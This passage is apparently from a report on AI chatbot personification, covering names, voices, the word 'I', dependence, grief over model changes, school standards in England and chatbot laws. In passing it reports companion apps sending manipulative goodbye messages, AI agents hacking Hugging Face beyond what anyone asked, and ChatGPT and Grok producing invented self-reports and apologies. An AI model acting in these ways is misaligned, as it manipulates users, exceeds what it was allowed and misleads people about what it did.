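Two other studies suggest that the user's character and situation matter. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes research in which people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods, reported more intimacy with a chatbot. They valued its predictability, which sets it apart from people. An anxious person might name a chatbot and come to depend on it without the name causing the dependence.

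In *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities*, Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined posts from three Reddit forums for users of AI companions. Women anthropomorphised chatbots more than men did, and adults more than teenagers. Posts that described a chatbot in human terms also tended to express more joy. Seeing the chatbot as a person may make users happy, or happy users may be more inclined to write about it as one. But joy isn't dependence, and someone who posts happily about a companion may cope well without it.

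People can also become addicted to chatbots for reasons that have little to do with companionship. In *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (2026), the journalist Karina Petrova reports on an analysis of online forums that traced the problem to chatbots' ability to grant almost any wish instantly. It identified three types: absorption in fictional role-play, reliance on a chatbot for company, and endless pursuit of information. A human name seems most relevant to the second type and least relevant to the third, since people can keep asking questions late into the night whatever the assistant is called.

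### What did people grieve?

Sudden changes to chatbots offer a different kind of evidence. If a company changes only one feature and users grieve, that feature probably mattered to them.

In February 2023, Luka, the company that makes Replika, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and faces, but many now changed the subject or refused. Users complained that Luka had "lobotomised" them, and some described the change as a bereavement. Luka restored the feature for existing users the following month.

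Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that the update led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, and that this feeling predicted mourning. The name evidently wasn't enough to preserve the companion's identity. But the update also removed a feature that people had used and often paid for, so some of the anger may have been about losing that feature rather than losing an individual.

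OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o separates these explanations somewhat better. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then removed it again in February 2026. GPT-5 could do nearly everything GPT-4o could, but many people found it colder. OpenAI said that the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back preferred its warmth and conversational style, and that some needed more time to move creative work to another model.

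Some users had given their ChatGPT a personal name. They could keep using it with GPT-5, but some felt they were now talking to someone else. Other users campaigned to save "4o", a technical label that had come to stand for a particular personality. So people may treat an assistant as an individual even if it doesn't have a human name.

| Event | Name | Manner of speaking | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
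| Replika's update, 2023 | Unchanged | Colder and more evasive | No erotic role-play |
| GPT-4o's replacement, 2025 | Still ChatGPT; users could keep personal names | Less warm, according to many users | Much the same or better |
| Soulmate's shutdown | Gone | Gone | Gone |

Nguyen and colleagues report that users of the companion app Soulmate described its closure as the loss of a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Their distress shows how strong the bond could be, but all of the app's features disappeared at once, so we can't tell which ones they missed.

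In the Replika and GPT-4o cases, people seem to have mainly grieved the loss of a familiar manner, which they experienced as a particular individual's character. This fits Brandt and Wang's suggestion that people want a companion to be consistent. It doesn't show that names are unimportant, because the features people miss later aren't necessarily the ones that first attached them. A name might help someone form a bond in the first week and matter much less by the time a company changes the model.

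The complaints also came from people who cared enough to post. Users who were less upset left little trace, so the complaints can't show how common such grief was. Grief alone doesn't prove emotional dependence either, since people also mourn friends they could live without.

In a cleaner test, researchers would rename some users' companions without changing the model, and change the manner of other users' companions while keeping their names. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Doing this to strongly attached users without their consent would be cruel, but researchers could try it with volunteers who had used a new chatbot for a few weeks and could switch back at any time.

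### When a bond helps

A bond with a chatbot can also do some good. In experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the improvement, which again suggests that the benefit comes from how the chatbot responds rather than what it is called.

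The MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't contradict this. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could compare text with speech but couldn't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without one. The two lines of research also cover different periods. Relief after a conversation, or over a week of them, may not last for months, and it could even encourage someone to rely on the chatbot instead of calling a friend.

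Nguyen and colleagues describe similarly mixed findings from other studies of companion users. Some people credit their chatbots with easing loneliness and reducing suicidal thoughts, while regular users who mainly want companionship tend to report lower wellbeing. Their lower wellbeing could be a reason they sought an AI companion rather than a result of using one.

In mental health care, a bond may keep people using something that helps them. ReachMD, a medical news service, reports on a trial in which 336 people used an AI program for an average of 83 minutes a week. They rated its warmth, empathy and professionalism, which together measured the "therapeutic alliance", or working bond between therapist and patient. Those who felt a stronger alliance used the program more (a standardised association of 0.31), and those who used it more had a greater improvement in symptoms (−0.58, where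 a negative number means fewer symptoms). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link between alliance and symptoms:

0.31 × (−0.58) = −0.18

The researchers reported no serious adverse events in the trial, and only four people in the AI group had a minor, temporary increase in distress. But they did not randomly assign how strong an alliance people formed with the program or how much they used it. People may have warmed to the program and kept using it because they were getting better, in which case making it friendlier would not improve anyone's symptoms.

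## Which rules and company policies already limit personification?

England's government tells companies that supply schools to avoid the phrase "I think" and names that suggest a person. The main laws on human-like chatbots, in China, California, New York and the European Union, don't restrict either. They mostly require companies to make clear that a chatbot is software, or limit how companies may encourage attachment. AI companies' own policies tend to be strict about software claiming to be human but allow more freedom with names and voices.

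### "This system generates suggestions"

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in England's schools and colleges. A section on emotional and social development, added on 19 January 2026, covers products that pupils use themselves. The department expects suppliers "not to anthropomorphise products", meaning not to personify them. Products should avoid statements such as "I think" and use phrases such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". They should also avoid names, descriptions, avatars and characters that could give an impression of personhood, identity or agency.

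The exception is role play with a time limit and a teaching purpose. In a French lesson, for instance, a pupil could order lunch from a waiter called Luc who says *je*. Once the exercise ends, the tutor should drop the name and the first person.

The stated aim is to protect pupils' emotional and social development, including from emotional dependence. Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026) quotes the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, on "high profile cases" that suggested a possible link between conversational AI and self-harm. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect discussions with students.

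A separate section on manipulation, which also applies to products for teachers, covers overtrust. It tells suppliers to avoid flattery, such as "That's a brilliant idea", and unjustified confidence. The evidence that these affect whether people accept wrong answers is better than the evidence about names or the use of "I".

### What happens if a supplier ignores the standards?

The standards are guidance on what the department "expects", so a supplier doesn't break the law merely because its tutor says "I think". The sections on filtering, security and data protection list laws that a compliant product could help a school or supplier obey, but the section on emotional development lists none.

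The pressure comes mainly from schools' buying decisions. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), which trains school staff, tells them to always follow the standards.

The law may become stricter. The campaign group 5Rights Foundation complained in *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that ministers would only "consider consulting" on a certification scheme. That consultation opened in November 2026. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself and could legally require companies to join if too few volunteered. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

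The standards don't explain how a certifier would decide which names suggest a person. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited people to design imaginary products that meet the standards, break them or raise real doubts about what the standards mean. The department plans to publish a selection as a guide.

The standards cover personal tutors and chatbots, but ministers may want to go further. A week after the consultation opened, Tes reported the view of Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, in *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026).

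### A maths tutor called Skye

Davies suspected in January that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new expectations. Several suppliers have since announced that theirs do, based on their own assessments. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, explained in a table how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards.

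The hardest case is Skye, a spoken maths tutor for pupils aged about seven and over. Its maker, Third Space Learning, presents it as a good example of compliance in a guide titled *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*. The guide says Skye's avatar is "plainly a robot, a blue blob with headphones", and that Skye tells pupils it is an AI and sends personal worries to a trusted adult. But the guide's summary of the standards' section on emotional development leaves out the advice on names and "I".

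The tutor keeps the name Skye in every lesson, so the role-play exception doesn't apply. Skye is a girl's name as well as a Scottish island, and whether it gives "an impression of personhood" is a matter of judgement. The robot avatar makes that impression less likely, though the voice may make it more likely.

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials, has an assistant called Aila, which is also a name that could belong to a person. Only teachers use Aila, so the section on emotional development doesn't apply. In *Choosing AI for your school?*, written for Oak, Urquhart (2026) says Aila still follows the same principles, with a neutral manner and no flattery, but she doesn't discuss the name.

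### Do wording rules miss the real risks?

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, argue that rules about wording may not address the underlying dangers. Libby Hills founded an education technology company, and Owen Henkel is an AI researcher at Oxford who helped build Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Rori's team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult.

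They cite the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which a more expressive voice did not leave people worse off than text, and the reanalysis by Cohn and colleagues, which found no effect from the pronoun "I".

Neither study shows that the English rule is useless. Both tested only adults, as Hills and Henkel acknowledge. A seven-year-old may be more likely than an adult to believe that a program that says "I" has feelings, though nobody has shown that the pronoun itself persuades children. The rule also covers far more than the short phrase that Cohn and colleagues changed. A tutor that follows the guidance would drop "I" throughout, along with any name, character or self-description that suggests a person.

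The guidance also includes the kind of protection that Rori's team chose. Under the guidance, products should keep to the learning task, avoid drawing out personal feelings and set time limits that pupils can't bypass. If a pupil shows signs of emotional dependence, the product should alert the member of staff responsible for safeguarding. Hills and Henkel are criticising one part of a much longer list of expectations.

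Their evidence is a stronger criticism of what the list leaves out. The standards don't mention an assistant's voice or gender, yet in the study of "I", the voice was the cue that made the system seem more human. An AI tutor could speak in a warm human voice and still follow the specific advice on wording, although an inspector might object that the voice itself implies a person.

Wording rules could also lead a supplier with limited time to fix the pronoun first and leave the alerts until later, because a school can check in a minute whether a tutor says "I" but may take months to notice that a pupil has become dependent on it. Skye's restriction to maths lessons written by teachers probably does more to prevent an unhealthy friendship than a new name would.

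For now, the rule on "I" is a precaution. The department says it may change the standards as evidence on AI's impact becomes available.

### Laws that regulate the relationship

Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly left wording alone.

| Rule | In force | Who must comply | Main requirements | Names, gender or "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's standards | Current version since 19 January 2026, as guidance | Suppliers to schools and colleges | Avoid suggesting personhood; limit and monitor use | Names and "I", but not gender |
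| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Providers of ongoing emotional interaction | Disclose that it is AI; don't induce dependence | None |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose if people could be misled; have a suicide protocol | None directly |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Disclose regularly; have a suicide protocol | None |
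| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI that interacts with people | Disclose unless it is obvious | None directly |

China's law goes furthest in regulating the relationship between users and AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law covers services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the banned practices, including excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependency.

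China bans virtual partners and family members for minors. The ban depends on the chatbot's role, so a company couldn't avoid it by giving a virtual girlfriend an impersonal name. Adults may have virtual partners, including ones with human names. Companies that refuse to correct a violation face fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is trivial for a large firm, but the authorities can also order them to stop providing the service.

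The Chinese measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education, provided there is no ongoing emotional interaction, so they probably don't cover a maths tutor like Skye. England's advice on names and "I" was written for such products.

Under California's law, human-like cues indirectly affect which rules apply to a chatbot. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its "anthropomorphic features" and its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It requires a clear notice if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A chatbot called Emma with a natural voice is more likely to need the notice than one called Service Assistant.

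It is uncertain how much more likely this is. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies may want to be cautious. The law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the imaginary bank's Emma.

In California, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, even if a reasonable person would not mistake it for a human. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the minor must also get a reminder at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age, at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. New York's definition of a companion depends more on behaviour, such as remembering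 earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings.

The EU's disclosure duty is the broadest because it isn't limited to AI companions. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Here too, a human name or voice could make it less obvious, so that the exception no longer applies. A company can comply by adding a notice and still keep its human-like cues.

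These notices should help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. They may do little about attachment or overtrust, because most people who use companion apps already know they are talking to software. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most of the people who followed GPT-5's advice knew this too.

### What the companies tell their assistants

In their documents, AI companies are strictest about software that pretends to be human. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets a business give the model another name and personality, but tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A user can still set up a story in which Claude plays a human. The business may keep confidential which model it uses, so a customer could know that an assistant called "Emma" is an AI without knowing that Anthropic made it.

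Google's policy on prohibited uses bars people who use its models from deceiving others by impersonating someone or passing off AI output as purely human work. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and said "um" without revealing that it was software. After criticism, the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. The same year, Microsoft published guidelines in which it told developers to be open about their use of bots.

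Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds. She opposed giving it a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. Four months later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that users would be able to make ChatGPT act like a friend or respond in a very human-like way if they wanted. The two statements are compatible, since Jang was describing the default, but the users who choose these options may be the ones most at risk of dependence.

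In 2024 and 2025 the companies' voice menus included labels like these, instead of "male" and "female":

| Product | Examples of voice labels |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ember, Sol |
| Claude | Buttery, Airy |
| Gemini | Vega, Orbit |
| Copilot | Meadow, Canyon |
| Siri | Voice 1, Voice 2 |

Such labels leave the choice to the user, but they don't make the voices neutral or show that a company wants its product to seem less human. In 2024, OpenAI said its criteria for choosing ChatGPT's voices included warmth and an approachable sound that inspires trust.

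Microsoft shows the clearest contrast between what a company says about personification and what it releases. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI division, argued in an essay that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person. In October, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional animated character called Mico, which changes colour and expression as the user talks. A face that reacts to what someone has just said could encourage people to see feelings in it, although Mico is a floating blob that nobody would mistake for a human, and Suleyman's main concern was AI that seems conscious. Apple's position is similarly mixed, because it tells developers not to call Siri "she" but has kept a woman's name for it.

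None of these companies has banned "I" from its general assistant. A supplier that builds a school tutor on Claude, Gemini or GPT therefore has to instruct the model not to use "I", which it normally uses in almost every conversation, and check that it keeps following the instruction. The Department for Education accepts that some of its standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but holds the school's direct supplier responsible for ensuring they are met.

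## Should designers resist personification, and what would that cost?

Designers have good reasons to leave out some human-like cues, but weaker reasons to remove them all. An assistant that claims to enjoy pizza gives users false information, whether or not anyone believes it. The objection to a human name or the word "I" depends much more on whether they harm users, and experiments have found little sign that they do. Removing the name or "I" would probably have few drawbacks, though most of the research on drawbacks concerns an assistant's tone.

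### Four arguments against personification

Critics argue that personification misleads people about what a system is, hides who is responsible for it, encourages dependence and reproduces gender stereotypes. Some of these objections would hold even if human-like design changed nobody's beliefs or behaviour.

| Argument | Holds without any effect on users | Needs an effect on users |
|---|---|---|
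| It misleads people | An assistant shouldn't claim to eat or have friends | A name or "I" makes people expect understanding that the system lacks |
| It hides who is responsible | A company should tell users which rules it made | People blame the assistant instead of the company |
| It invites dependence | Nothing | People come to need the assistant because of its name, voice or manner |
| It reproduces stereotypes | A company shouldn't present its servants as women | People expect real women to serve, or treat them worse |

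*Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?* (Hill, 2025), a New York Times article, gives a clear example of a chatbot giving false information about itself. Hill's young daughters wanted to call ChatGPT "Captain Poophead", and it suggested "Spark" instead. When the eight-year-old later asked Spark about its favourite food, it said pizza, which it called "perfect for sharing with friends". Claude and Gemini also named favourites, but they first explained that they had no real experience of food or animals. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has long criticised human-like software, told Hill that such talk is entertaining but "a deceit".

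The word "I" is harder to call deceptive. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's behaviour, told Hill that it is just how anything that speaks refers to itself. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist who worked with ELIZA's creator, is far more worried about chatbots than Askell is, but she objects to chatbots that perform empathy, not to their use of "I".

*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) argues against human-like features that serve no purpose, and rewrites a chatbot's reply to a question about the feeling of sun on the skin. One edit removes "I" by changing "I don't have a physical form" to "Generative language models do not have a physical form". Both sentences are true, so the new one is less personal but no more accurate. Another edit replaces "I understand that many people enjoy" the sun with wording that attributes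 this claim to the data used to develop the model, which tells readers where the claim comes from.

A philosophical argument by Marchegiani shows why personification's effect on users matters to this debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument's two premises. The first is that talking to chatbots is likely to make people falsely believe that chatbots have some human attributes. The second is that these beliefs reduce people's autonomy by leading them to follow social rules that don't fit the situation. Someone might keep chatting past bedtime, for example, to avoid seeming rude. The first premise is a factual claim, and it could be true of a chatbot's voice but not of its pronoun. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed changed human-like framing directly, so its causal effect is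 hard to estimate.

### Who is speaking when Grok apologises?

Shneiderman's complaint about "I" began in 2023, when ChatGPT told him "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He proposed a reply making clear that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) similarly argues that chatbots' use of "I" and "me" helps create the illusion of a conversation partner, when the program is producing text that nobody is accountable for.

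Ball describes a case in which personification caused confusion. News reports treated an apology signed "Sincerely, Grok" as a statement by xAI, the company that makes Grok, but a user had asked the chatbot to write a "heartfelt apology". The apology said xAI was reviewing its safeguards, but Grok couldn't investigate anything. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* describes a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son had manic and delusional conversations with it. ChatGPT wrote at length about how it had failed him, in text that resembled an error analysis but wasn't based on one.

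In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Sean Goedecke (2026) says he thinks the worry about responsibility is mistaken. He points out that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI hacked another company, OpenAI would be to blame, and nobody would need to deny that interns are human. That is a good reply to the claim that human-like language logically excuses a company, but it doesn't show how people actually assign blame. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators.

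Companies can fix much of this without giving up "I". An imaginary company called Larkfield could have its assistant write "Larkfield doesn't let me forge references", which makes clear who set the rule and still sounds natural. Apologies need a different fix, because a chatbot shouldn't describe an investigation it hasn't carried out, whatever pronoun it uses.

Bender and Inie also claim that human-like language promotes misplaced trust, but their case for this is weaker. In Inie's earlier survey, people showed no overall preference for trusting products described in human terms.

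### Dependence and stereotypes

Dependence is a reason to avoid a cue only if the cue makes people dependent, and nobody has shown that a name or pronoun does. The evidence against some things companion chatbots do is better. Freire and colleagues describe an audit by De Freitas and his colleagues, which found that companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages intended to keep the user talking. One app, Flourish, didn't do this, so the tactic is a choice, and a companion with no name could use it just as easily.

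*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) adds evidence on stereotypes by showing that chatbot replies written in a more human-like style also tended to read as warmer, more feminine and lower in status. Its measure of human-like style, HumT, resembles AnthroScore but is applied to what a chatbot writes instead of how people describe it. HumT uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". "Hello!" gets a positive score, and computer code gets a negative one. GPT-2 also produced the scores for warmth, femininity and status, so the association may partly reflect its own stereotypes, although human raters broadly agreed with the scores for each quality.

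If the association is real, a company that makes its chatbot friendlier may also make it sound like a stereotypical female servant, even if the chatbot has no name or voice. A designer could avoid this by making the chatbot less deferential, while still letting it say "I".

### The case for human-like assistants

Goedecke's main argument is that describing AI agents in human-like terms helps people predict what they will do. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and Goedecke notes that some planned while others carried out the plans, some sacrificed themselves for the group and some refused to cooperate. These behaviours are unsurprising if agents are thought of as roughly human-like, but each needs a new explanation if they are thought of as ordinary programs. Goedecke compares this with saying that a chess program "is trying to protect its king", which explains a move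 better than a list of calculations would and doesn't imply that the program is conscious.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest wording that makes people the subject of the sentence. They would change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which is clearer about who decided what. The same method works badly for the Hugging Face attack, because "OpenAI's staff used agents to hack Hugging Face" would suggest that the staff had ordered it. Goedecke has the stronger argument in cases where agents act in ways that nobody asked for.

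But a good way to describe agents isn't necessarily a good way to design them. An engineer can expect a group of agents to form a hierarchy without giving any of them a human name. Thinking of software as human-like can also lead to bad predictions. The mother who questioned ChatGPT got only an imitation of an explanation, though she had some reason to expect a real one, since people can often explain their mistakes.

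Another argument is that human-like assistants are easier to use. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes human-like design as a deliberate strategy that lets people talk to a system in familiar terms, with less mental effort. The management professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), finds AI easiest to work with if you think of it "like an alien person". The blogger anotherpanacea argues in *What "I" Means, Technically* that the pronoun "I" gives a conversation a centre, but is also a product choice that helps companies keep customers.

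Critics can accept most of this and still question whether personification makes chatbots easy to use. Chatbots may be easy to use because people can write to them in ordinary sentences. If so, they would be just as easy to use with technical names and fewer pleasantries.

Askell has a different worry, that a more tool-like Claude might not object to a dangerous request. Tools have no judgement or ethics, she told Hill: "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built'". Shneiderman's rewritten refusal shows that a program can turn down a request without sounding like a person, but Askell's concern is about more than wording. Claude learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people, so training it to act like a tool might also weaken the judgement it picked up from that writing. This is plausible, but Hill's article reports no test of it.

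Warmth may also help people who are lonely or unsure of technology, as some users of companion chatbots report, but those who could benefit most may be the most at risk of harm. Freire and colleagues describe a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. This use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially when people used it intensively or confided a lot. That is only a correlation, but designers shouldn't assume that more warmth is better for lonely users.

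People personify even plain systems, as Abercrombie and colleagues concede. Understanding the technology may not stop them. In one study that Freire and colleagues cite, students who spent a week learning to program conversational AI felt closer to Alexa afterward and thought it more intelligent. This is a good reason not to promise that a plain design will prevent attachment, but it does little to justify adding more cues, because people might see a little humanity in a plain assistant and much more in one with a voice and a life story.

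### What technology workers report

For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 30 US technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. Many liked typing requests in ordinary language and refining them step by step, but they also worried that fluent answers hide mistakes. One content manager said that a chatbot is intuitive because "it just answers like a person", but that this makes errors harder to notice. An engineer recalled a wrong command that could have badly damaged a computer system, and said accuracy mattered far more than seeming human.

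One designer reported that users in their company's research wanted to use natural language themselves but had little interest in human-like output. If that is common, companies could keep the convenience that Xiao and colleagues describe and drop much of the personality. One designer's account of one company's research is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the results of *HumT DumT* on what people prefer.

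The workers had few rules to follow. One engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI without first defining what it means to be human. The policy analysts, however, made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse. They worried mainly about fake documents and convincing scams, which removing an assistant's name would not stop.

These discussions took place in October and November 2023, and only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models. They show the concerns of people who were using early chatbots at work, not what the designers of current assistants know.

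### What if the assistant's feelings might matter?

The arguments so far assume that an assistant has no interests of its own. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) consider the possibility that some AI systems have interests, and propose that a system's design should prompt emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. An entity has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car presumably doesn't.

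People can care too much or too little about a machine. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a parent who feels drawn to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot instead of emergency dental care for a child. They also imagine a company that puts an AI with all the interests of an adult human inside a bland box. The AI yearns to live, but it can only display "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N".

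The proposal gives designers a reason to avoid needless signs of personhood. If a tutoring program is only a tool, a voice that sounds hurt when a pupil logs off invites sympathy the program doesn't warrant. A name matters less, since it seems to have little effect on how human an assistant appears, let alone on how sorry people feel for it.

Designers also have reason not to force a model to deny that it could have feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that while experts disagree, a model asked about its moral status could express uncertainty and explain the reasons for it. The rewritten reply in *Mirages* instead states flatly that language models "do not have personal experience or emotions". Enforced denial could also hide suffering, if there were any. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company whose sentient assistants want nights and weekends off but are designed to express satisfaction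 with a 168-hour week.

Denying sentience may not work, because a user might believe a label that reads "I am not sentient" and still feel sorry for the expressive face above it.

Freire and colleagues object that designers can match users' feelings to a system's moral status only if they know what that status is. They think the most defensible assumption is that existing machines aren't conscious, because there is no independent evidence that they are, and they advise against interfaces that encourage people to infer that they are. Schwitzgebel and Sebo partly answer this objection by proposing that a system be given more features, such as a face or voice, the more likely it is to have moral status. But nobody knows what voice would convey a 5 per cent chance of sentience, and the same voice will affect different people differently.

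For current products, the two positions lead to similar designs, with few displays of emotion. They differ mainly on what an assistant should write when someone asks whether it has feelings, and one honest answer could fit both: "There's no good evidence that I do, but experts disagree about whether a system like me could."

### What would removal cost?

No experiment seems to have removed only the name, gender or "I" from a commercial assistant and measured the effect on sales. Most of the measured results below come from changing an assistant's tone.

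| Possible cost | What is known | Measured or conjectured? |
|---|---|---|
| Less engagement | People wrote longer prompts to an enthusiastic travel assistant | Measured, for tone |
| Fewer sales | Neutral and enthusiastic versions both sold more subscriptions than one with no tone instructions | Measured, for tone |
| Losing customers to a friendlier rival | Lionel Robert expects a robot that jokes and smiles to outsell a plain one | Conjectured |
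| Less popular answers | People preferred less human-like answers | Measured, for tone |
| Less clarity | Bender and Inie admit that their alternatives can be clunky and longer | Conjectured |
| Worse answers | A model trained to sound less human performed as well as before | Measured, for tone |
| Less accessibility | Some people may find a plainer system harder to use | Conjectured |

The sales result comes from *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 282 users of Tern, a travel-planning service, to one of three assistants. One was instructed to be enthusiastic, one was instructed to be neutral and expressionless, and one had no instructions about tone. Users could pay $5 for one itinerary or $29 a year.

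The assistant with no instructions did worse than both of the others, including the neutral one. That is not what we would expect if warmth sold subscriptions, since OpenAI's models are usually fairly friendly. Perhaps a consistent tone of any kind helps, or perhaps the result is due to chance, because each group had only about 94 people. Either way, the experiment gives a company little reason to fear that a neutral tone will lose it money. The longer prompts may not be a benefit either, since they could mean that people enjoyed themselves or that they had to explain more.

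Robert, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Hill that dependence is a problem for users but "good for business". He may be right over a longer period than Tern's experiment covered. Most of the evidence on what people prefer concerns single answers. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky used more than 400,000 examples from records of how people use and compare chatbots, and found that people tended to favour the less human-like replies. Participants in their user study found pleasantries such as "happy to help" wordy, and some felt that phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" were deceptive. But someone who picks the briefer of two replies today might still miss the pleasantries after a month without them.

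Resisting personification can make an assistant less accessible, depending on what a company removes. Someone who can't see a screen needs speech, and someone who struggles with menus may need to ask questions in ordinary language, but neither needs the assistant to have a human name. Removing the voice could shut some people out, which is a reason to treat it differently from the name, even though the voice does more to make an assistant seem human.

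### Full removal, neutral defaults or user choice

Removing every human-like cue suits products that do one job. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Hill that AI has the most promise when it focuses on specific tasks. Few people would want a mapping app to ask why they are making a trip. Shneiderman also points to the cash machines of the 1970s, which some banks gave a human persona to reassure nervous customers. The best known, Tillie the All-Time Teller, had a blond portrait. Such personas didn't last, and Shneiderman expects chatbots to lose theirs too. However, cash machines don't need to hold conversations. It is much harder to remove every human-like cue from an assistant that people use for open-ended conversation, and they may personify it anyway.

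A company that uses neutral defaults keeps its assistant conversational but doesn't give it a character. The assistant has a descriptive name and no stated gender, makes no claims about a private life, and uses "I" where avoiding it would be awkward. Users choose from several voices during set-up, so no single voice becomes the standard. This approach avoids false claims and the stereotype of the female servant, with few apparent drawbacks.

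Letting users choose respects their freedom. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare emotionally misleading AI to cigars and beer, which adults may enjoy at some risk to themselves. They suggest that the law might allow companies to sell it to adults with clear labels but not to children. But choice is a limited safeguard, because people can't agree to a deception they haven't noticed, and designing a companion may itself strengthen the user's bond with it. For most general assistants, neutral defaults with more personal options for adults seem the best compromise.

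### A tutor, a bank and a companion

Three imaginary products show how the right choices depend on the job.

| | Maths tutor for schools | Bank assistant | Companion for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Maths Practice" | "Service Assistant" | The user's choice |
| Voice | Text, with speech for pupils who need it | Text, with speech on the phone | The user's choice |
| Gender | None stated; a choice of unlabelled voices | None stated; a choice of unlabelled voices | The user's choice, with no default |
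| "I" | Only in timed role play | Yes, but it names the bank when explaining the bank's rules | Yes |

The tutor has the fewest human-like cues because England's standards ask for this, the tutor's users are children, and a program can easily teach fractions without a character. Prompts such as "Try the next step" don't need an "I". The name also avoids the word "tutor", which Bender and Inie consider an overclaim because it suggests that software can replace a teacher. The school keeps speech available because some pupils read poorly. A gender-ambiguous voice wouldn't solve the gender problem, because most listeners would still hear a man or a woman.

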